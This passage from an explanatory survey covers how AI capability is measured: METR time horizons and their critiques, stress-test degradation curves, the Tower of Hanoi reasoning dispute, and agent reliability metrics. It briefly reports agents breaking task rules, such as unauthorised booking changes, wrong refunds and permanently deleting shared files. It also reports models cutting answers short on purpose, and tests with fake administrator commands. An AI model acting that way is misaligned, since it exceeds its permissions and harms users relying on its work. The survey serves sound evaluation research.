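METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating difficulty without human times. It applied the two-parameter IRT formula to models' results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the estimated difficulties with the human times for 170 METR tasks. A straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task 2.26 times as long.

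Researchers can also use the line to estimate how long a new task would take a human without timing anyone on it. They use models' results to place the task on the difficulty scale, then use the line to convert that difficulty into a time. Using this method, Liu and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every six months.

To model how difficulty depends on human time, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time with a smooth curve, shared by all the models, that could flatten but not turn downwards. The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although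 both are tenfold increases.

These two findings are compatible because a straight line can fit METR's whole range of task lengths well and still be wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. The tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours, and that stretch covers only about a quarter of the range on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted held-out task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the correction matters most for older models such as GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes.

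A breakdown point gives little information when it falls in a flat stretch, where the success rate barely changes with task length. If a model's success rate falls by only five percentage points between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, another model that is five points better throughout could have a horizon 15 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian warn that new flat or steep stretches may appear on longer tasks.

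They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, and the points almost coincided with METR's horizons once the scales matched. METR's horizons may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its tasks, even where they are inaccurate as lengths of time.

Outside software, the time a task takes people is often a weaker guide to how hard it is for models. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work, sorted tasks by how long people need. Of the tasks over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those under 30 minutes. Many of the short tasks require precise timing or close attention to the screen, which people hardly notice as effort. A model's horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't reliably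 predict how long a task it can handle in an office application.

### Errors in the human timings

METR's fit treats each task's human time as exact, but people vary widely in how long they take on the same task. In its March note, METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

Random errors of this size bias the horizons. Many of the longest recorded task times are probably too high, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The errors also push 80% horizons down. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the timings in steps, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. On this estimate, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon should be about 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published 12 hours.

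After the same correction, four different curves gave similar horizon estimates, between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, included the uncertainty in human task times when estimating the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

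ErnestScribbler also counted failed human attempts. If someone gives up after three hours, the task probably takes longer than three hours, and including these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. Counting failed attempts and METR's adjustment for noise change the horizons by similar amounts in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

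The estimated growth rate is much more reliable. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that stretches all horizons by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged. However, METR may have assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

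### A typical task or a random one

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so 80% success on one-hour tasks can mean 80% on a one-hour task of average difficulty or 80% on one picked at random. Suppose a model succeeds 97% of the time on the easiest third of one-hour tasks, 85% on the middle third and 40% on the hardest third. Its success rate is above 80% on a task of average difficulty but only 74% on one picked at random.

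Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, in which the choice of definition changed 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a horizon of about 21 minutes for a typical task and less than one minute for a random one, compared with the 15 minutes METR had published.

Moss first read METR's figure as describing a typical task. METR researchers replied that it is closer to the figure for a random task, because the fit uses every run on every task, including those unusually hard for their length. Moss accepted that METR does not calculate the figure for a typical task, but doubted that its curve gives the figure for a random task without modelling the spread of difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a model that included this spread, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about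 twice as long as METR's, not many times shorter. The statistician suggested that the two models differed because Moss's treated errors in experts' guesses of task length as real variation in difficulty.

METR has the stronger case on what its number means. Someone who gives a model whatever one-hour task comes next needs the average success rate over all such tasks, and a curve fitted to all the runs estimates that average. The estimate's accuracy at 80% is less certain. The alternative curves in METR's March note often gave longer 80% horizons, which suggests that the published horizons are more likely to be too short than too long.

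### Constant failure rates and half-lives

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task requires. Its success rate then falls by half each time the task grows by one 50% horizon:

P = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks.

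*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models a task as n independent steps. If the agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Success falls to 50% at about 69 steps when the error rate is 1% per step, and at about 138 steps when it is 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles this 50% horizon, so a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. This may partly explain why horizons have grown exponentially.

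The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive, allows the failure rate to change:

P = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. According to Zhao, Hamilton fitted this curve in 2026 and found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that agents' failure rates decline during a task.

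Both curves can have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and still give very different horizons at other success rates.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 4.6 hours | 8.1 hours |

At 80% success, the constant rate gives almost the same horizon as the logistic curve with a slope of 1.2. At 20% success, the Weibull curve gives 8.1 hours, while the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 20 hours. In METR's cross-validation, the Weibull and logistic curves predicted held-out tasks about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer either, but the choice still greatly affects estimates of rare failure or rare success.

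Zhao shows that Ord's second conclusion doesn't follow from the curves either. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. Its average success rate would be 73% on 30-minute tasks, 58% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks. If we treat these figures as a single survival curve, the agent has a 27% risk of failing in the first half hour, a 20% risk in the second and about a 12% risk in each of the next two. The risk seems to decline only because the agent tends to fail hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy ones.

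Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate. The slope is in this range when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In that case, the failure rate within each task could be constant, but it could also rise. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations, but only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

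Zhao tested that condition in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Each model did the same kind of task at two lengths, one with twice as many steps as the other, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on these steps was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that a long task shouldn't be treated as a short one with more steps added. It also means a company can't tell from a horizon curve alone how much it would gain by splitting a long job into parts or checking an agent's work halfway through.

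### The state of the measurements in November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR's task suite was almost too easy to measure the best models. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results as of 20 November. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

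The 27 hours and Opus 4.6's 12 hours come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio between them isn't a precise measure of progress. METR (2026) acknowledged when it enlarged its suite in January that changing the pool of tasks slightly changes what it estimates. But the new tasks address the main weakness of the old suite, which had too few long tasks to show where the strongest models break down.

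The update also includes work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean a model can do 27 hours of research that depends on judgement.

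## Stress tests and degradation curves

A stress test keeps the task and its right answer fixed and worsens the conditions, whereas a time horizon comes from giving a model longer and longer tasks. For example, a stress test might blur the scan of an invoice a little more each time. Adding a second currency and a late fee would make it a harder task, because the model would have to do more to reach the answer. A better scanner would help with the blurred invoices but not with the currency conversion.

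The main kinds of stress are:

- noisy input, such as misspellings, static or a blurred image
- rewording that keeps the meaning
- irrelevant material mixed in with the facts that matter
- a longer context, meaning more text for the model to read before it answers
- tool faults, in which a tool, sensor or database returns an error or a wrong value

Any stress test can turn into a different task if the designer pushes it too far. Enough blur on an invoice makes an 8 look like a 3, and then nobody can read the amount due. Designers therefore need to check that the original answer still holds at the most severe level of degradation.

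### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 categories. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which set the pattern for later stress tests. It contains 75 versions of ImageNet's test images, made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and heavy file compression, at five severities each. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on these corruptions, because doing so would make a network look more robust than it is.

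For each kind of damage, they add up a network's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential earlier network:

corruption error = Σ E(network) / Σ E(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds of damage, as a percentage. A companion measure subtracts the error rate on clean images before dividing, so it counts only the errors the damage adds.

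| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Added errors, AlexNet = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rose slightly more between clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks. Larger networks such as ResNeXt-101 improved on both measures.

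The comparison with AlexNet is somewhat unfair to ResNet-50, which had more accuracy to lose. AlexNet classified 56.5% of the clean images correctly, so damaging the images could lower its accuracy by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's could fall by up to 76.1 points. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for labeling foggy photographs.

### Reducing a curve to one number

A degradation curve plots a model's success rate against the severity of the stress. If a₀ is the success rate without stress and aₖ the rate at level k, an evaluator can summarise the curve in several ways:

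- absolute loss: a₀ − aₖ
- relative loss: (a₀ − aₖ) / a₀
- area under the curve: roughly the average success rate over all levels
- collapse point: the lowest level at which success falls below a chosen share of a₀, such as 80%

Suppose models G and H have these success rates.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 60% | 30% |
| Model H | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

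Both models lose 60 points, or two thirds of their score, by level 5. The area under the curve is 76% for G and 56% for H. G falls below 80% of its unstressed score at level 4, and H does so at level 1. Reporting only the loss at level 5 would hide G's good performance under moderate stress.

The area depends on how the designer spaced the levels, just as an average score depends on a test's mix of items.

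Collapse points are sensitive to chance because a single unlucky level can produce one. Suppose a model scores 90% without stress and has a true success rate of 78% at all five stress levels. Its collapse threshold is 72%, so it never really collapses. But with 50 items per level, the model has about a 12% chance of scoring below 72% at any given level, and a nearly 50% chance of doing so at one or more of the five.

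### Absolute and relative loss can disagree

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models on school arithmetic problems without stress and at five stress levels. The loss columns below come from the two ends of each model's curve.

| Model | No stress | Level 5 | Points lost | Share of score lost | Error rate multiplied by |
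|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 65% | 33 | 34% | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 46% | 48 | 51% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 41% | 48 | 54% | 5.4 |
| phi4-mini | 72% | 41% | 31 | 43% | 2.1 |

Phi4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, lost slightly fewer points under stress than o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. O4-mini lost a smaller share of its score, but its error rate rose by a larger factor because it started at only 2%. For a buyer who expects level 5 conditions, the most useful first comparison is the success rate at that level, where o4-mini leads by 24 points.

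The same disagreement appears in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, in which Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested models that estimate something hard to measure, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors' readings. They simulated faults in one sensor at a time, raising the severity in 20 steps. The ten kinds of fault included drift, noise and a reading stuck at one value. Across nine datasets, ModernTCN had a lower average error under faults than PatchTSMixer (1.40 against 1.71, where 1 would mean the best result on every dataset). But faults multiplied ModernTCN's normal error by 2.1 and PatchTSMixer's by only 1.4, largely because PatchTSMixer was less accurate to begin with.

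Brandt and colleagues also report the lowest severity at which any single fault makes a model no better than always guessing the average. Beyond this collapse point, the model is no longer worth consulting. ModernTCN reached it at the mildest severity tested on four of the nine datasets.

Faults do less harm when something detects them. Brandt and colleagues trained one model with randomly chosen sensors blanked out. Its error rose by an average of 48% across all simulated faults, but by only 3% when a detector replaced the faulty reading with that sensor's usual average. An AI agent may cope better with a tool that reports an error than with one that returns a believable wrong number, though this study did not include language models.

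### Floors and ceilings

A flat curve can mean that the items were too easy. Suppose a stress makes every item two units harder on the Rasch scale. A model whose ability is five units above the items' original difficulty drops from 99% to 95% accuracy, while a model one unit above it drops from 73% to 27%. The first model loses 4 points and the second loses 46, even though the items became harder by the same amount for both.

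Guessing causes the opposite problem at the bottom of the scale, where it can make a weak model look robust. On a test with four options per question, one model might fall from 90% to 30% and another from 40% to 26%. The relative losses are 67% and 35%, so the second model seems more robust. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from each score, the losses are 92% and 93%. Both models have lost nearly all their accuracy above chance, and the second model's drop looked smaller because it started closer to chance.

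### When the last level is a different task

Golsefid started with 100 problems from GSM8K and had a language model write stressed versions of them. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the 5,673 candidates, which left 4,473 tests. For most kinds of stress, the level depends on how much of the text changed, so a version meant for level 3 counts as level 2 if it changed too little. This makes the levels reproducible, but a large change in the text doesn't always make a problem much harder for a model.

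The next table gives each model's success rate under six kinds of stress, with more weight on the more heavily altered tests.

| Stress | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Noisy input | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Changed formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
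| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Longer context | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Of the two weaker models, misspelled and garbled words badly hurt phi4-mini but hardly affected GPT-4o mini, which struggled with extra text. All four models did worse when the problem came with contradictory instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator.

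In the longer-context tests, Golsefid padded each problem with unneeded material on the same topic. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within about a point of their unstressed scores, while GPT-4o mini lost 24.5 points and collapsed at level 3. phi4-mini scored higher with padding than without, perhaps because the checks let through more versions of the easier problems. GSM8K problems are only a few sentences long, so these results are weak evidence of how a model would handle a hundred-page contract.

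The models' average scores across all the tests fall gently up to level 4 and then steeply at level 5. Much of that steep drop comes from a seventh group of tests, in which the questions have no answer and the model should say so. Each of the five levels in this group is a different problem.

| Level | What is wrong with the question | Correctly handled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing information | 92–95% |
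| 2 | fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| 3 | a value nobody can know yet | 36–74% |
| 4 | an invented person or thing | 33–67% |
| 5 | an impossible premise | 7–8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini |

An impossible premise might be a box of 12 eggs from which someone takes 15. The three larger models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number, even though the prompt for this group told them to explain why they couldn't answer such questions. Failing to notice a bad question is a real weakness, but it doesn't measure how well the models do arithmetic under stress. In the other tests, a program scores the replies by comparing numbers, while here GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested, judges them.

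Golsefid attributes the drop at level 5 to the impossible premises, but the published scores show that they can't be the whole cause. o4-mini got 65% at level 5 despite scoring no more than 8% on impossible premises, so these can make up at most about 38% of that level's tests. All four models took the same tests, so this limit applies to the others too. Even at a 38% share, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged no more than about 70% on the rest, compared with 94% without stress. Impossible premises therefore explain at most about two thirds of its drop, and the same is true of GPT-4o mini. Conflicting instructions probably explain much of the remainder, since Gemini 2.5 Flash also collapsed on those at level 5.

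The impossible premises don't explain any of phi4-mini's fall, because it did better on them (47%) than on level 5 as a whole (41%). Leaving them out would raise the other three curves and lower phi4-mini's, ending its tie with GPT-4o mini.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A similar problem was central to a public argument in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. These are series of increasingly hard tasks rather than stress tests, but they produce the same kind of curve.

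One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

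Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles of increasing size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, most collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Past these points, models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

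Part of the sharp drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi comes from measuring difficulty by the number of disks, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that averages one random error every 370 moves would solve 92% of puzzles with five disks, 71% with seven, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten. Plotted against the number of disks, its accuracy seems to collapse suddenly, even though its error rate per move is constant.

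Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three objections:

- From six pairs upwards, River Crossing has no solution with the three-person boat in the experiment, yet the models got a zero for failing to solve it.
- A full list of moves for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, and models sometimes cut long lists short on purpose. One wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".
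- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded, although there were too few trials for a reliable figure.

The objection about River Crossing is clearly right. As with the impossible premises, the hardest puzzles had become a different task, and here the grader could not credit the correct response. The objection about the token limit is weaker, because listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and attributes it to models stopping too soon.

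Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles, along with towers of more than 12 disks, and defended the rest. They point out that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically comes around move 100 of 1,023, long before a model could run out of tokens. They also argue that writing a well-known program doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps itself.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of output length on Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so long answers can't be the whole explanation. On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number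 of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with two-person boats, including the three-pair puzzle on which most of the Apple team's models had collapsed, so that collapse was not a weakness of reasoning models in general.

### Planning failures or accumulated slips

A model could fail a long puzzle because it can't find a plan or because it makes a mistake while following one. To separate these causes, Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, kept the Tower of Hanoi at ten disks, gave three models an explicit rule for choosing each move, and varied only how many moves they had to list. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, even though the models had no planning to do.

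They explain this with a formula in which small errors in how a model picks out the relevant earlier text build up until one is large enough to change the output. The formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q, which roughly counts the wrong outputs that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r·c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, including multiplication and reversing lists, much better than a constant chance of error per token did. Raju and Netrapalli note that a different assumption about how the errors build up fits about as well, so the good fit doesn't prove the mechanism. The experiment with the explicit rule is stronger evidence, because it shows directly that a collapse can happen without any failure to plan.

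Shojaee and colleagues also found that supplying the procedure didn't help, so the two groups largely agree on the facts. They disagree about whether following a long procedure without a mistake tests reasoning. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* cites the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who objects that such puzzles mainly require following an algorithm the way a computer does. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* sides with the Apple team but concedes that many people also fail with eight disks.

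For someone deciding how to use a model, the cause of a failure matters more than what it is called. Checking each step or having the model write a program can remedy accumulated slips, but neither helps a model that can't find a plan.

Later work shows that the collapse point can move a long way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a combination of methods that let language models complete a Tower of Hanoi of over a million moves (about 20 disks) without a mistake. A model working alone would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to do that even half the time.

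*Lost in Context* (2026) supports part of Lawsen's argument. It divides failures on the Tower of Hanoi into those caused by a lack of capability and those caused by "context anxiety", a tendency to stop early despite having room to continue. Context anxiety accounted for 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1, two of the main models in the Apple study. The share was 11% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two models can therefore collapse at the same number of disks for different reasons. The high shares for the two Apple study models are hard to reconcile with the early wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found, but they analysed only answers in the requested format, which may have excluded some that stopped early.

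### When a collapse point belongs to the model

A collapse point measures the model's ability only if every level of the test has a correct answer that the test's grader would accept. Designers can check this by giving the hardest level to a reference solver or a few people. For example, a simple search program would have shown that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six pairs and a three-person boat.

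The items should also be the same at every level. If automatic checks reject the stressed versions of some problems, the evaluator should exclude those problems from the unstressed score too. Otherwise a model can appear to improve under stress, as phi4-mini did with longer contexts.

Evaluators should then vary conditions that are not part of the stress, such as the answer format, the token limit or the wording of the prompt. If the collapse point does not change, it probably reflects the model. If it does change, for example from eight Tower of Hanoi disks to more than 15 when the model is allowed to write a program, each figure describes the model under one set of rules, and users should look at the figure that matches their intended use.

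Finally, a claim that a model's success rate collapses to zero needs enough attempts to support it. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a level, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

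## Consistency, clustering and severity of failures

Repeated attempts also show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents both succeed 70% of the time on a set of ten tasks. Agent J always solves the same seven tasks and never the other three, while Agent L has a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt. One attempt per task isn't enough to distinguish them.

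Two measures can. The at-least-one rate, often written pass@k, is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts. The all-k rate, written pass^k, is the share it solves in every one of k attempts. If p is the chance of success on a task and attempts are independent, both are averages over the tasks:

at least one = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

all k = average of p^k

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
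|---|---|---|---|
| J | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| L | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |

Agent J fails the same three tasks every time, so retrying them is pointless. Once a firm knows which tasks they are, it can give them to a person and leave the rest to the agent. Agent L almost always produces at least one right answer in five attempts at a task, which helps anyone who can recognise a right answer, including an attacker. But it could fail on any task, so none is safe to leave to it unattended.

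Real agents fall between these extremes. METR reports results for GPT-5, an August 2025 model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With six runs per task, its at-least-one rate was therefore about 67% and its all-six rate about 33%. If every task had been a coin flip, only about 3% would have ended the same way all six times. GPT-5 was therefore closer to agent J than to agent L. Six successes don't prove that an agent will always solve a task, though, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run will succeed six times in a row 53% of the time.

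### Four dimensions of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The other three are robustness, which is how well an agent copes with changed conditions; predictability, which is whether its stated confidence matches its results; and safety, which the paper defines narrowly as how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm that does. Twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, cover the four dimensions.

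| Dimension | Metric | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task |
| | Actions (two metrics) | 1 − average difference between runs, in the types of action and in their order |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation / mean for cost, time and similar |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, rewording (three metrics) | accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
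| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | chance that a success had higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

Agent J's outcome consistency is 1, because it also fails consistently, and agent L's is 0.16. With only five runs per task, L would score about 0.33 on average, since a few runs often agree by chance. This metric is not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent with an average success rate of 95% can't score below 0.81, while one at 50% can score 0.

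The predictability metrics measure different things. If agent L reports 70% confidence after every task, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, so its confidence can't help a user choose which results to check. The Brier score, 0.79 in this case, penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so Rabanser and colleagues use it alone to represent predictability. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

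### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers ran every task five times. They also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

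Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed every time.

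Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the instructions were reworded, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search.

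Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. On GAIA, the agents' confidence now roughly matches how often they fail, but it has not become a better guide to which tasks they fail. A firm that wants to send only doubtful results to a human reviewer needs discrimination more than calibration.

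Faulty tests can make an agent look less reliable than it is. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Dropping the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Dropping them didn't reliably improve consistency or robustness.

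The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Where possible, the researchers set temperature to zero to reduce randomness in a model's choice of words. They note that this may overestimate reliability, because agents sometimes need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy. Reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran on their defaults, so comparing their consistency with that of other models isn't entirely fair. None of the 15 models belongs to the GPT-6 generation.

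### Severity and the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has twice deleted documents permanently from a shared drive. Neither accuracy nor consistency reflects the difference. To measure it, they had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission. It also rated the severity of errors, which the researchers converted to weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

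safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

The newest leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and high-severity violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and does severe harm on the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the harmful 1% would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, which a tiny gain in consistency could offset. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a separate hard requirement.

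The separate safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because four minor violations count as much as one that destroys a company's data. Choosing between these two agents requires the number of violations at each level of severity, which the researchers also report for τ-bench. Even those counts can miss rare events. If an agent has a 1% chance of causing a disaster on each run, there is a 27% chance that it will cause none in 130 runs (five for each of the 26 tasks).

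### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time, which is easy to guard against, or on different tasks each time, which is not. Rabanser and colleagues consider the argument that developers should simply make models more capable instead of measuring reliability separately. They accept it for perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that new benchmarks get harder as models improve.

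At a given accuracy, the range of possible all-k rates depends on the number of runs. The rate is lowest when the agent is equally likely to fail every task, as with agent L, and highest when it fails the same tasks in every run, as with agent J.

| Average success rate | All 5 runs succeed | All 100 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
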